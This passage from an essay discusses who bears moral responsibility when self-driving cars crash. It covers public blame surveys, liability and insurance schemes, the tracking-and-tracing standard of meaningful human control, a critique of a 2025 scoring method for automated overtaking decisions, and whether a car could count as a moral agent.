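| The secondary driver took over and hit a pedestrian whom the car would have missed | The secondary driver | The secondary driver, whether human or machine |
| The primary driver headed for a pedestrian and the secondary driver didn't step in | Both | The human, if the other driver was a machine |

Participants were willing to blame a machine when it alone had made the mistake, but they blamed it less when a human had also made one. The researchers warned that the public may therefore react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that relying on juries to set safety standards could leave the cars poorly regulated. The Florida jury's decision to put most of the fault on the driver rather than on Tesla is consistent with this, but one verdict can't confirm it, and the driver's bad behavior could also explain the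 decision.

These answers show whom people blame, which may not be who deserves it. Participants read a short story and knew nothing about what the engineers had tested or which warnings they had ignored. A distracted driver is also easier to picture than a badly chosen threshold. A survey of German participants, reported on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, found that people's judgements also depended on who was affected by the crash, though the victim's identity has no bearing on whether the developer took enough care. A survey of onlookers cannot establish what the developer knew or could have done differently.

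### What manufacturers and users owe

If users can't prevent crashes, the manufacturer is the natural candidate for responsibility. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin agree that the manufacturer probably knew, or should have known, about a flaw that tends to cause accidents. But they worry that full liability would make companies give up on self-driving cars, when even a 5% reduction in accidents would save hundreds of lives a year in a country like the United States. They would therefore limit manufacturers' liability, but not for a company that knowingly sells a car with a major safety defect, as they say Ford did with its Pinto.

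Safer cars also kill some people who would otherwise have lived. Lin points out that cutting road deaths from 32,000 to 16,000 a year might mean saving 20,000 people while 4,000 others die. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that this is no different from introducing seatbelts, provided that the cars don't raise the risk for any identifiable group. They argue that what matters is each person's risk when the decision is made. This is a good defence of introducing the cars, but it doesn't apply to deaths among the 4,000 that a better setting would have prevented.

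Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also give users a share of the responsibility. Anyone who uses a car puts others at risk, even if the car drives itself, so all users should share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. If a million users had 100 serious crashes a year, costing €500,000 each, every user would pay €50 a year. It would be wrong to blame a user whose car happened to crash, because that person did nothing the others didn't do.

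The scheme could give developers less reason to fix their software, since users would pay for the crashes. Insurers should therefore be able to recover the money, as they can in Britain, when a crash results from a setting the developer should have changed.

### Tracking and tracing

Most of these questions arise after a crash. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard in 2018 that developers can apply beforehand, called meaningful human control. It doesn't require anyone to hold a steering wheel. It has two conditions:

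- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant reasons of the people concerned, such as a cyclist's need for space or a legislature's reason for banning overtaking.
- **Tracing.** At least one person understands the system well enough, and has the right position, to answer for what it does.

A car can meet one condition without the other. A network might make a car drive considerately around cyclists although nobody at the company can explain why or is in charge of that behaviour, which satisfies tracking but not tracing. Uber's one-second delay could have satisfied tracing but not tracking. Engineers had chosen it for a reason they could state, so someone could in principle have answered for it, but it made the car fail to respond to a pedestrian's most urgent interest.

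Tracing is the harder condition to meet in a large company. An engineer may understand a network but have no power to delay its release, while the executive who approves the release may not understand the test results. Neither satisfies the condition alone, so the company has to let the engineer delay the release or make sure the executive understands the results.

### Measuring whether a car responds to reasons

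Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) measure tracking with a score in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*. They simulate much the same scene that the 18 experts judged, with a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, a speed limit of 30 km/h and a double line that forbids overtaking. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind.

Three people have a reason at stake, and each gives every trajectory a mark between 0 and 1:

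| Person | Reason | When the mark falls |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Obeying the lane rules | The further the car crosses the line |
| Driver | Saving time | The longer the car stays behind the cyclist, after a grace period |
| Cyclist | Safety and comfort | The closer the car comes, and the longer it follows closely |

The software calculates each mark many times along the trajectory and takes the average, F. It then combines the three averages:

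score = B × (w₁ × F₁ + w₂ × F₂ + w₃ × F₃)

The w's are weights that add up to 1. B is a balance factor that equals 1 when the weights are equal, shrinks as they become more unequal, and is 0 if anyone's weight is 0.

With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving the policymaker much more weight made staying behind the best option, and favouring the cyclist led to overtaking with the large gap. Small changes in the weights sometimes switched the result abruptly, as they did with the Munich planner.

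The smallest gap scores best even though the cyclist's safety counts for a third of the score, partly because the researchers' formula averages safety over the whole trajectory. A car that comes a metre too close lowers the cyclist's mark by 18%, but if that lasts one second of a ten-second trajectory, the average falls by only about 2%. A brief near miss therefore barely lowers the score, although one second is long enough to knock somebody off a bicycle. The Munich planner avoids this by using the highest risk along the trajectory.

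The formulas also contain a trade-off that the weights don't show. Crossing the line by a metre lowers the policymaker's mark by 18%, whereas waiting five seconds beyond the grace period lowers the driver's by 63%. The policymaker's mark would fall that far only if the car were five metres over the line, at or beyond the far edge of the road. Both formulas use the constant 0.2, but one applies it to metres and the other to seconds. Even with equal weights, then, the car doesn't treat obeying the law and saving time as equally important. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a police officer may regard any crossing of the line as simply illegal.

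The balance factor can't change which trajectory the car picks, because it depends only on the weights and so multiplies all four trajectories' scores by the same number. If a developer gives the cyclist a weight of 0.01, the total score shrinks, but the cyclist's safety still has almost no effect on the car's choice. An auditor can use the factor to spot lopsided weights. To protect the cyclist, a developer would need something like a minimum score that every trajectory must reach for each person.

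These faults can be fixed, and a strength of the method is that an outsider can find them. Suryana and colleagues suggest that an approval authority could use it without seeing a company's source code, either to check the car's choices against stated priorities or to infer the priorities from the choices. So far they have tried it only in a simple simulation with one cyclist. It also measures only tracking, so a car could get a perfect score even if nobody at its company is able to answer for it.

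### Whether the car could answer for itself

Responding to reasons in Suryana and colleagues' sense would not be enough to make a car a moral agent, because the car would only be following marks and weights that people had given it. A moral agent would have to understand why injuring a cyclist matters and be able to notice that a weight was wrong. It would also have to answer for what it did by giving its real reasons and changing its conduct when the criticism was sound.

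The philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss takes a similar view in Uniaktuell's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026). Hoffmann-Kolss says that to be responsible, an autonomous system would also have to be aware of the good and bad consequences of its actions and make independent decisions. Even a large language model doesn't meet this standard, in this view, because it imitates what it has learned and has no opinions or desires of its own. Sebastiano Panichella, a computer scientist interviewed alongside Hoffmann-Kolss, replies that such models have passed the Turing test, which requires a machine to seem human in conversation, so one could argue that they do decide for themselves.

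Neither argument is decisive. People also learn their values from others, so learning a value doesn't prove that one merely imitates it. And a machine that talks like a person may not mean what it says. The explanations from NVIDIA's model improved while matching its driving less well, which is why fluent reasons are weak evidence.

Lauwaert and Oimann add that a being can be responsible only if blame can affect it. They think blame can't affect today's machines, but they don't rule out that it could affect future ones. They imagine a scientist replacing a person's nerve cells one by one with microchips that do the same job. If the person could still feel pain at the end, being made of chips would not prevent feeling. Feeling wouldn't be enough for responsibility, though, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds them morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

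Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders set a much lower standard for moral agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They consider what a system does and leave aside whether it is conscious. They define an agent as something that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules by which it does so. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

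A self-driving car clearly interacts with its surroundings and acts without waiting for a command. A fleet that learns from its own recordings also changes its own rules, with engineers' help, though a single car whose software stays fixed between releases does not. On this view, a car that keeps driving into closed lanes could count as a source of moral evil even if it understands nothing.

This is a useful way to think about repairs, because people can correct or withdraw a harmful system without first settling whether it has a mind. But Floridi and Sanders think a machine can be accountable without being responsible, since they reserve responsibility for agents with the right intentions and mental states. So calling a car a moral agent in their sense does not excuse its makers.

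Even if a car were a full moral agent, its makers wouldn't be free from responsibility. Sparrow assumes that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously, but everyday cases suggest otherwise. If a bus company hires a driver it knows is reckless, and the driver kills someone, the driver is responsible for the driving and the company for the hiring. A developer that released a car able to make its own moral judgements would be in the company's position. It would have to show that it had good reason to trust those judgements and had acted on any signs that they were poor.
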